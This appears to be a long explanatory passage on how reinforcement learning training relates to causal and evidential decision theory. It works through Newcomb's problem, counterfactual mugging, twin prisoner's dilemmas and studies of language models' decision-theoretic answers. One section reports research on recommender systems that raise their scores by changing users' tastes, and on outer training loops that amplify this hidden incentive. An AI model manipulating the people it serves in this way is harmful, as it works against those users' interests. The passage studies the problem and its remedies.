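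Two-boxing fits that description. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 has mostly one-boxed so far, earning about 9.9 on average. When it explores by taking both boxes, it earns 14.9 on average. That can push its average for two-boxing above 9.9, and the agent then switches to two-boxing. The opaque box is then almost always empty, so two-boxing earns about 5.1 and its average soon drops below 9.9 again. On average, each exploratory step leads to about one more step of two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes about 98% of the time.

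An agent that has mostly two-boxed keeps two-boxing, because two-boxing earns it 5.1 and exploratory one-boxing earns it only 0.1. The conditions on frequencies allow both patterns if ε falls slowly to zero. The first agent does not contradict the convergence theorem, because it keeps switching and its policy has no limit. But the theorem does not imply that every value learner two-boxes. A softmax agent that cools slowly does end up two-boxing, because its policy changes gradually enough for its values to keep up.

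### Action values for agents that forget

Bell and colleagues assume that the agent can see which state it is in, and leave imperfect memory to later work. For forgetful agents, how the learner estimates values matters. We can calculate the effect in the absent-minded driver problem, where the payoffs are 0 and 4 at the exits and 1 at the motel.

If the driver waits until the end of each trip and then credits the final payoff to every action he took, the average payoff he records for each action equals its CDT value under generalised thirding. The two actions have equal value at the best policy, where he continues with probability 2/3.

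SARSA doesn't wait. When the driver continues past the first exit, the next observation is another exit that looks the same, so the update uses the table's own entries as an estimate of what follows. This treats the second exit as though it were as valuable as an average exit. If the driver continues with probability p, leaving has an average payoff of 4p/(1 + p). For the two entries to agree on a common value v, the entry for continuing requires

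v = (v + p)/(1 + p)

so v = 1, and the entry for leaving then gives p = 1/3. That policy has an expected payoff of 1 instead of 4/3. It is also where learning leads, because continuing has the higher entry if p is below 1/3 and the lower entry if p is above. The environment does not respond to the policy here. The error comes from using one entry for two places with different prospects.

### Predictors that read the act

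The same algorithm can one-box if the predictor's forecast depends on the act. If the predictor foresees the act itself with 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so a value learner comes to prefer one-boxing. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) applied unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They report that the algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility, a phrase that usually means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

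EDT also recommends one-boxing against such a predictor. The learner's entry for one-boxing is the average reward that has followed one-boxing, so it reflects the correlation between act and prediction. If the predictor reads only the policy, act and prediction are uncorrelated while the policy stays fixed. One-boxing on a particular occasion is then no evidence that the box is full, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act to an agent that already knows its own policy.

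An agent's choices can also depend on how its reward is computed. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees how much money it made, but the overseer's theory determines this if the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate the money. In the second case, with boxes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an EDT overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A CDT overseer scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever it believes about the contents of the opaque box. A value learner would learn which act has the higher score. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and leaves open which theory describes existing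 reinforcement learners, a question he and his co-authors took up in 2021.

### Learning the values of whole policies

A learner can avoid ratifiability by keeping a separate value for each policy it might follow. For example, it could keep a table with eleven entries, one for each probability of one-boxing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent picks an entry, follows that policy for an episode while the predictor reads it, and averages the result into the entry. In the version of Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, the entry for one-boxing with probability p approaches 5 + 5p, so the agent learns to one-box. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the best entry in the corresponding table is p = 0.7, worth 6.65, just short of the optimum. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, such a learner would settle on a single move.

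*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives the general argument. Someone who faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems can choose whatever has been followed by high rewards before. The average reward after each choice estimates expected utility conditional on that choice, so the procedure leads to EDT. Oesterheld describes the result as trivial to prove. It is interesting because the learner never has to decide which counterfactuals are correct, which no observation can test.

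Whether this favours one-boxing on a given occasion depends on whether the learner assigns values to policies or to acts. If it assigns them to policies, the average for each policy includes everything the environment does in response to it, so the learner moves towards higher U. If it assigns them to acts and the predictor bases its prediction on the policy, the averages leave out that response.

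Evolution can produce one-boxers without any individual comparing payoffs or learning during its lifetime. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models two populations, predictors and "predictees", whose members meet at random. Predictors can observe a predictee's type. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Selection favours the one-boxers because the predictor responds to the type and the type determines the payoff.

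With ten observations, two actions and eleven possible probabilities at each observation, a table of policies needs 11¹⁰ entries, or about 26 billion, while a table of action values needs only 20. Policy gradient methods avoid the large table by using the slope of U to decide how to change the policy, but they have to include the response term to match the policy learner in these problems.

### Infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb's problem

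Another approach gives the agent a model of how the environment responds and has it choose among policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a first implementation of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Where the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst of them.

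In the Newcomb test, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy k reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2k − 1) + (1 − k). At k = 1 this is p, and at k = ½ it is a coin toss. The expected utility is

U(p) = 10 · [p(2k − 1) + 1 − k] + (1 − p)

with slope 20k − 11, so one-boxing is best if k exceeds 0.55 and two-boxing is best below that. The agent calculates the value of each policy in a finite set, selects the best and samples an act from it. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, it chose the optimal policy throughout the range from k = 0.5 to k = 1 and earned the corresponding reward. At k = 0.9 the optimal policy earns 9. A learner that settled on the ratifiable policy would earn 2, because two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing whatever the policy is.

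The experiment mainly checks that the program works, since the researchers give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and leave it nothing to learn. They compare its choice with the calculated optimum. They also compare it with CDT and EDT agents, but by argument, without running those agents. The worst-case rule makes no difference when the agent knows the environment exactly, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that evaluated policies with the same model would choose the same p.

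In the one experiment where the infra-Bayesian agent learns under this kind of uncertainty, the environment does not respond to the policy. The agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, and in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes causes a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary, greedy Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When most worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's belief was correct, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret (shortfall from the best policy) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

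## What counts as ex ante in training: start states, episode boundaries and copies

Ex ante expected utility is an average, and in training an engineer decides what goes into it by choosing the situations in which episodes begin, how often each occurs, when an episode ends, and whose reward counts. These choices play the role of a prior in decision theory, which is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it observes anything.

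They also limit what a trained policy can be updateless about. Suppose a coin lands heads in some training episodes and tails in others. U includes both, so a change that loses money after tails still raises U if it gains more after heads. But if someone tossed the coin once, before training began, and it landed tails, every episode takes place in the tails world. U has no term for heads, so what would have happened after heads can't affect the policy.

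### Counterfactual mugging

The counterfactual mugging depends on what counts as ex ante. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on tails.

Let q be the probability that the agent pays when asked, and suppose that on heads the predictor pays out with the same probability. Then

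U(q) = ½ · (−100q) + ½ · 10,000q = 4,950q

Training that follows the full slope of +4,950 ends at q = 1. The resulting policy pays even though the agent only ever hears the request after tails, so it does what an updateless agent would do. Two other ways of training lead to refusal:

| How the engineer trains | Slope in q |
|---|---|
| Both outcomes occur, and the heads reward counts towards the disposition to pay | +4,950 |
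| Both outcomes occur, but the heads reward earns the disposition no credit | −50 |
| Every episode begins with the request | −100 |

Ordinary REINFORCE follows the −50. On heads the agent takes no action, so the $10,000 has nothing to reinforce. That reward belongs to the environment-response term, which REINFORCE leaves out. All the updates come from the tails episodes, which are half of the total and in which paying costs $100.

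The −100 has a different cause. If every episode begins with the request, U does not include the heads outcome, and refusing is the best policy for that training distribution. Adding the response term would not help, because the engineer already has the correct gradient of this U. Her objective is different from the one in the −50 case, where the objective was right but the gradient was wrong.

Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and the deal will never recur. An ideal updateless agent can still pay, because its prior probability of heads was ½. A training run has no prior beyond its episodes, so the full gradient raises the probability of paying only if some episodes contain heads.

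The fraction of training episodes that are heads, h, doesn't have to be one half. The full slope is 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h exceeds 1/101. An engineer might oversample tails episodes, in which the agent is asked to pay, because the agent has a choice only in those. Training would still lead to paying with 95% tails, but it would lead to refusing with 99.5% tails, although the predictor's coin is fair in both cases.

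The best policy also depends on what other episodes the training includes. One of Nesov's readers proposed a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose the agent meets this second predictor in a fraction m of its episodes and the first predictor in the rest. Always paying when asked is worth 4,950(1 − m) and always refusing is worth 10,000m, so paying is the better policy if m is below about 0.33. The readers disagreed about whether someone who has just met the first predictor should still give the second any weight, but in training the second predictor's weight is the fraction of episodes in which it appears.

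### Is it rational to pay?

By the time the predictor asks for payment, the coin has landed tails and the agent can no longer get the $10,000. Nesov stipulates that the agent's decision will affect nothing else, and he grants that paying seems absurd at that point. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and it isn't evidence of heads to an agent who already knows it landed tails.

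The argument for paying evaluates the policy before the coin toss. One reader asked people to imagine the predictor apologising that it would have given them $10,000, but its simulation of them refused to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when asked. Another reader replied that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed. Causal decision theorists can also reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that a disposition may be worth having even though the act it leads to is irrational.

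People split differently on a more everyday version. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 on one of the last two lottery tickets for you. One of the two wins $10,000, and he picks the other. Several of Nesov's readers thought that you owe him the $100. But as one of them pointed out, you will go on living next to him, so the money is partly an investment in the friendship. You have no such relationship with the predictor to maintain by paying.

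The argument for paying is stronger in a symmetric variant. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Yet once asked, the agent still saves $100 by refusing, because the reward depends only on what it would have done in the other case. Someone who cares only about the outcome that actually occurred can consistently refuse, but will predictably end up poorer than someone who pays.

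Paying also commits the agent to acting on its prior, which may be bad. This is a practical problem for trained policies. One that learned to pay may keep paying after deployment if the request looks the same as in training, even if no predictor ever rewards it there.

### Episode boundaries

The problem changes if the predictor keeps coming back. The LessWrong Wiki reports an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the agent should then pay to improve its chances in the next round. Paying also seems right under CDT, since it causes the later reward.

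Suppose the predictor pays $10,000 on heads if the agent paid the last time it was asked. With a fair coin, heads comes up once on average between requests, so each $100 payment brings in an average of $10,000. If an episode contains many tosses, ordinary REINFORCE credits the payment with the later reward, and the agent learns to pay. If the engineer instead ends the episode after every toss, without changing the predictor, the reward arrives in a later episode and REINFORCE counts the payment only as a $100 loss.

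REINFORCE thus assumes that any action in an episode may have contributed to that episode's reward and that no action outside it did. This is correct for chess, where the board resets after each game. An animal that learns throughout its life gets no resets, so REINFORCE without episode boundaries could not make its first update until the animal died.

Discounting replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes 50 steps after an action has only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. A learned critic can signal much sooner that the agent's prospects have improved, but only if it has learned to predict the later reward. Either way, training relies on some assumption about which acts lead to which rewards.

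Engineers sometimes want the episode boundary to keep actions from earning credit for later rewards. A recommender system, for instance, can raise its score by changing its users' tastes instead of predicting their clicks better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how to keep a learner from doing this. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Training the recommender on immediate reward alone can hide the incentive to change users, because later benefits then earn no credit.

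### Outer loops that reward what the inner loop ignores

Krueger and colleagues found that this protection can fail when a second learning process selects among the learners. Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
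|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent with discount factor γ therefore benefits from cooperating if γ is above ½. The researchers set γ to zero, so the agent should defect, and any tendency to cooperate would mean that the hidden incentive had influenced its behavior.

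If the agent cooperates with probability c, its immediate reward has a slope of −½ in c. Its long-run average reward is (c − 1)/2, which has a slope of +½. REINFORCE with γ = 0 follows the slope of the immediate reward, and the agents it trained almost never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It measures performance by the reward at the last step before the comparison. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 at that step and one that always defects gets −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. Learners in large populations often ended up cooperating, and shorter intervals between comparisons made this more likely.

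Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off between comparisons. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and so tends to have a higher reward. That is close to how EDT would evaluate cooperation. To separate the effect of this correlation from that of a longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only for intervals longer than one step.

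Q-learning with γ = 0 can keep cooperating even without an outer loop. It did so 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, though five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Its policy changes slowly, so it usually repeats its previous action, and the learned values of cooperating and defecting stay close together. Something similar happens with the ε-greedy learner that mostly one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

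As a remedy, the researchers tried "context swapping", in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. Cooperating then benefits the next learner in that copy, and gives the cooperator no advantage over that learner in the outer loop's comparison. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

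Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender where users became more interested in the topics of articles they were shown, and users with little interest in the articles drifted away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy, so tests on weak learners may miss it. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify such an influence but not how large it is on real platforms.

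This kind of selection doesn't need an algorithm. If a company trains ten recommenders on immediate clicks, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it is also rewarding effects on users that the training ignored.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

With context swapping, each learner's actions affect another learner's future instead of its own. If the learners share weights, the result depends on which learner's reward is credited to each action.

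In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one agent each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both copies cooperate with probability c, each can expect

U(c) = 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + 2(1 − c)² = 2 + c

The slope is +1, so the best shared policy is to cooperate. If the other copy's probability of cooperating is instead fixed at d, cooperating is worth 3d and defecting is worth 5d + 2(1 − d) = 2 + 3d, so the slope is −2 for every d. The two slopes differ by 3, which is the rate at which an agent's expected payoff rises with its copy's probability of cooperating.

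Sharing weights is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. Suppose an engineer lets one network play both sides, and updates it after each game using the actions of both copies:

| What each action gets credit for | Average slope per copy |
|---|---|
| The reward of the copy that took it | −2 |
| The sum of both copies' rewards | +1 |

In the first case, the network learns to defect against itself, and its reward falls towards 2. The engineer could also get a slope of +1 by crediting one copy's reward to the actions of both copies. This is the ordinary score-function formula for an agent that acts twice in one episode.

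Language models behave as we would expect from the −2. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source models through play against current or earlier versions of themselves, crediting each player only with its own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, average rewards settled at the level that greedy players get. The games had many rounds, so the models could have learned to reciprocate cooperation, but they did not learn this under this kind of training.

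The researchers also define a variant in which every agent optimises the sum of all rewards, as in the second row of the table. This variant is weak against other agents that exploit unconditional cooperators. Agents trained on their own reward learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that cooperated too readily when run with little reasoning.

Piche and colleagues therefore prefer Advantage Alignment. This method gives an action extra credit for benefiting the opponent if the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and reverses the sign of that credit if the agent has been doing worse. Models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. The method requires both players' rewards during training, but not afterwards.

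Whether training leads to cooperation also depends on how often the agent meets a copy. Suppose the opponent is a copy in a fraction s of the training episodes and a stranger with a fixed policy in the rest, and the agent can't tell which it is facing. Even with full credit for the copy's behaviour, the slope is s · 1 + (1 − s) · (−2) = 3s − 2, so training leads to cooperation only if more than two-thirds of the opponents are copies.

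### Teams that share a policy

The prisoner's dilemma is awkward because each copy has its own payoff and can gain at the other's expense, whereas the members of a team all get the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a result for teams whose members have interchangeable roles. If a shared policy is a local maximum of the team's payoff, no single member can improve that payoff by departing from the policy, however large the departure.

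The argument is the same as the one linking stationary policies to CDT equilibria, with team members in place of one agent's repeated visits to an information set. To first order, the effect of a small change by all members is the sum of the effects of each member changing alone. So if it helped for one member to switch alone, a small shift by all members in the same direction would also help, and the policy would not be a local maximum.

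However, two members who change together may still do better. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving taxis each choose between a group that needs to go home and a group that needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If each taxi independently chooses the work group with probability p, U = 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p = ½. An engineer who then retrains only one taxi gains nothing, because every policy earns 1.5 when the other taxi chooses at random. If she retrains both with separate weights, even the smallest difference between them grows until each taxi always chooses a different group and they earn 2.

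Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a shared local maximum remains a local maximum under such joint changes if and only if it is deterministic. They then searched for the best shared policy in small games with two to five players, taking the best of 20 attempts because the true optimum was unknown. In games with random payoffs, the best policy found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game, so this kind of instability may be common. For some types of game, a single search reached the best policy as little as 24% of the time, but the best of ten searches reached it at least 87% of the time.

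Trying to specialise isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Robots with a shared policy can't agree on which of them should choose b. If each chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

The theorem doesn't cover the twin prisoner's dilemma. Always cooperating is the best shared policy there, but either copy would gain 2 for itself by defecting. If both copies cared only about their total payoff, the game would become a team problem, and a lone defection would lower the total from 6 to 5. A CDT agent would also keep cooperating if both copies cared only about the first copy's payoff and neither knew which copy it was. If the other copy cooperates, the expected gain from cooperating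 rather than defecting is ½ · (−2) + ½ · 3 = +½. The same reasoning supports one-boxing for an agent that may be a simulation.

### Similar learners with separate weights

Agents from different developers share neither weights nor rewards, so each treats the others as part of its environment. Training can still lead them to cooperate if an agent's influence on the others takes effect before the episode ends.

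In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on a prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds per episode. Half of an agent's opponents were other learners. The rest followed randomly drawn fixed rules, which gave a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other, both under the policy gradient method A2C and under a new algorithm that plans with a learned model. Agents that trained only against other learners, or were told who their opponent was, ended up defecting against each other.

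The researchers argue that an agent facing unknown opponents must work out their strategy and adapt within the episode. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the opponent chooses its moves so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms. To test this, they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents never received credit for each other's rewards. But an agent's move changed what its opponent did a few rounds later, and the ordinary gradient included the benefit to the agent because those rounds were in the same episode.

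In one comparison, removing the fixed-rule opponents also meant removing the new algorithm's initial training on games between such opponents, so either change could have contributed to the defection. The experiments cover only one game and small networks.

Similar agents can also cooperate by treating their own choices as evidence about each other's, as EDT recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. Two of these agents may be alike because they come from the same base model or because they found the same solution to a task.

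As with a predictor that reads only the policy, this works only while the agent is unsure of its own policy. Suppose it thinks that it and its twin are equally likely to both cooperate 95% of the time or both cooperate 5% of the time. The probability that its twin cooperates is then 0.905 if it cooperates and 0.095 if it defects. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting about 2.3. But if the agent knew that both policies cooperate 95% of the time, and the twins randomised independently, defecting would be better by 2. Gradient training with full credit for both copies has a slope of +1 in either case, because it compares policies and does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

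Existing language models change their behaviour when they are told they are playing against themselves, but not in a consistent direction. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player receives 10 points per round and may put some into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it evenly. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.2 points if the other player's contribution stays the same, but gains 0.6 if the other player always matches it.

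In some games the researchers told each model, falsely, that its opponent was the same model. When both were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, this lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points, according to the paper's table, although the text describes a decrease. A second study reworded the prompts, did not repeat the rules every round and did not ask the models to explain themselves. For the same pairs of instructions, the differences shrank to about 0.6 points or less, and their direction varied by model.

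## Whether trained networks carry these decision rules to new problems

The claim that training "produces a CDT agent" can mean three things:

- The training process favours policies with a high U, or with a high value of whatever its updates actually climb.
- On the training problems, the finished policy acts as CDT recommends.
- The network reasons as a CDT agent would, and applies that reasoning to problems it never met in training.

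The theorems about stationary and ratifiable policies concern the training process and behaviour on the training problems. They do not establish how the network reasons or what it does on other problems, because the gradient only reflects situations that occur in training.

### Two networks with the same training record

Suppose a network gives each option a score of w₁c + w₂e and is more likely to choose an option the higher its score. Here c is how much higher the option's payoff is than the alternative's, holding fixed everything the act does not cause, and e is how much higher the average payoff is for agents who choose the option than for agents who choose the alternative. CDT ranks options by c, and EDT ranks them by e.

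An engineer trains two such networks on ordinary problems, where c and e are always equal. One network starts with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Only the sum of the weights affects the score, so the networks behave identically. U also has the same slope in both weights, so every update adds the same amount to both. The difference w₂ − w₁ therefore stays at −1 in the first network and +1 in the second throughout training.

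Both networks now face Newcomb's problem, with 5 in the transparent box, 10 or nothing in the opaque box, and a predictor that is always right. For one-boxing, c is −5 and e is 10 − 5 = +5, so the score is 5(w₂ − w₁). Training never changed w₂ − w₁, so the network that started at (1, 0) will probably two-box and the one that started at (0, 1) will probably one-box.

A language model starts reinforcement learning with weights from pretraining, in which it learned to predict a large amount of text. Its behavior on an unfamiliar problem may therefore depend on which ideas that text connected.

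Behaviour that matches a theory is also weak evidence that a model reasons by that theory. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models that act like Bayesian decision-makers after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The researchers point out that such a model might choose without forming beliefs and calculating expected utilities from them. They therefore also examine the network's internal representations and intervene on them to see whether its choices change accordingly.

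Still, a decision procedure can sometimes carry over to new problems. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers at Microsoft first asked models for the probabilities of outcomes, then trained them to choose the action with the highest expected utility given those probabilities. The skill often transferred to new subjects and wordings. But this was supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers. Also, if the probabilities do not depend on the action, CDT and EDT agree on the correct answer, so a model could learn the procedure without favouring either theory.

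### What language models say about decision theory

In December 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test skill, such as working out what EDT recommends in a given situation, and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether the model itself would recommend one-boxing.

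According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 paper found that models with more skill at decision theory were more likely to one-box, as were models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Anthropic ran the questions on its own models for the system card (its report on its tests) of Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, describes the relation between skill and agreement with EDT as nearly linear. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, has no section on decision theory.

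This trend does not show what causes the attitudes, because a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in its pretraining text, instruction tuning (training to follow requests and give answers people like) and reinforcement learning all at once.

It isn't clear that the trend is towards EDT. Many people who write about these problems online prefer functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, but petting the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem, as CDT does. Members of the dataset's team explained in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all their questions, so the graph fits either theory about equally well. Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT when asked directly.

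Opus 4.7 does not follow FDT consistently either. Cooper reviewed the attitude questions on which it did not fully agree with EDT and set aside those that also measure something else. She thinks FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of the remaining 17, so on those 13 the model departed from both theories. One question she set aside asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will make an agent behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could answer no for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

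#### Prompts that change the stakes

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All seven one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. The author then replaced the $1,000,000 prize with $1,001, and only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing.

If the predictor is right with probability k, one-boxing is now worth 1,001k and two-boxing is worth 1,000k + 2,001(1 − k). EDT therefore recommends one-boxing only if k exceeds about 99.95%. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that two-boxing was worth about $20 more with a 99% accurate predictor, but Grok still chose to one-box. Grok seems to have repeated a familiar conclusion rather than applied EDT. Claude's answer is easier to defend because it assumed that one-boxing would yield $1,001 and two-boxing $1,000, which is true if the predictor never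 errs.

The post suggests several reasons why the models agree, including the opinions in their pretraining text and the preferences of the human raters who helped tune them, but it does not test them. One forum commenter argued that anyone who brings up FDT is probably a fan of it, so a model that names FDT may be giving the answer the user seems to want.

#### Games against similar models

Asking models to play a game avoids some of these problems. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.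 Each figure is based on only ten answers.

To describe this behaviour, the researchers suppose that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise doesn't change. Take the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). If both players are defecting, one that switches to cooperation expects 3b instead of 2, so switching is better if b is more than 2/3. At b = 0 this reasoning gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it gives what EDT recommends to exact copies.

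The models' written reasoning supports the same interpretation. A second model classified the reasons they gave, which were mostly about raising their own payoff and seldom about raising the total. As similarity rose, their reasoning more often included the argument that the other player would reach the same conclusion. But Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An EDT agent could justify cooperating in that case only if it took the mention of a score as evidence of similarity.

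These were prompts to finished models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to defect against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* provides the most direct evidence about transfer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 short scenarios. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The model decides for one vendor, and a copy of the model reading the same text decides for the other. If both hold, each gets 1, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1. None of the scenarios mentioned prisoners, defection or decision theory.

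At each step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to a scenario. The researchers scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's mean. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns about 0.8 points and a defecting one about 1.8, so training reinforces defection. The average payoff falls during training, as it did for the network that played both sides in the last section.

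After 70 steps the model had settled on defecting. In sample answers from steps 1 and 35, Kimi reasons that the copy will do whatever Kimi does, and holds the price. In the sample from step 70, Kimi also mentions that the other vendor is a copy, but reasons that slashing the price pays more whatever the copy does.

The change carried over to abstract questions. The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On the attitude questions from DTBench, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The net change was about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor.

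The wording of a question still mattered a great deal, as some follow-up questions about LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular, show:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Given that most LessWrong users one-box, do you favour CDT over EDT? | 11.8% yes | 25.4% yes |
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | 0 of 20 yes | 18 of 20 yes |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that dilemma? | 0 of 20 yes | 0 of 20 yes |

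The model gave incompatible answers to the last two questions, since LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperating, so it had not adopted CDT as a single rule for every context. Training seems to have made some arguments from pretraining more likely to come up, and mentioning LessWrong brought back others.

#### What the result could mean

The comparison is between the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so neither pretraining nor instruction tuning can explain the change by itself. Reinforcement learning could have caused it in several ways.

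Kimi may have learned to reason causally, or it may have learned only to defect and then favoured CDT because text about the prisoner's dilemma so often connects the two. One commenter who prefers FDT proposed the second explanation, and thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting in this setup too, because the grading rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average, which not every answer can do.

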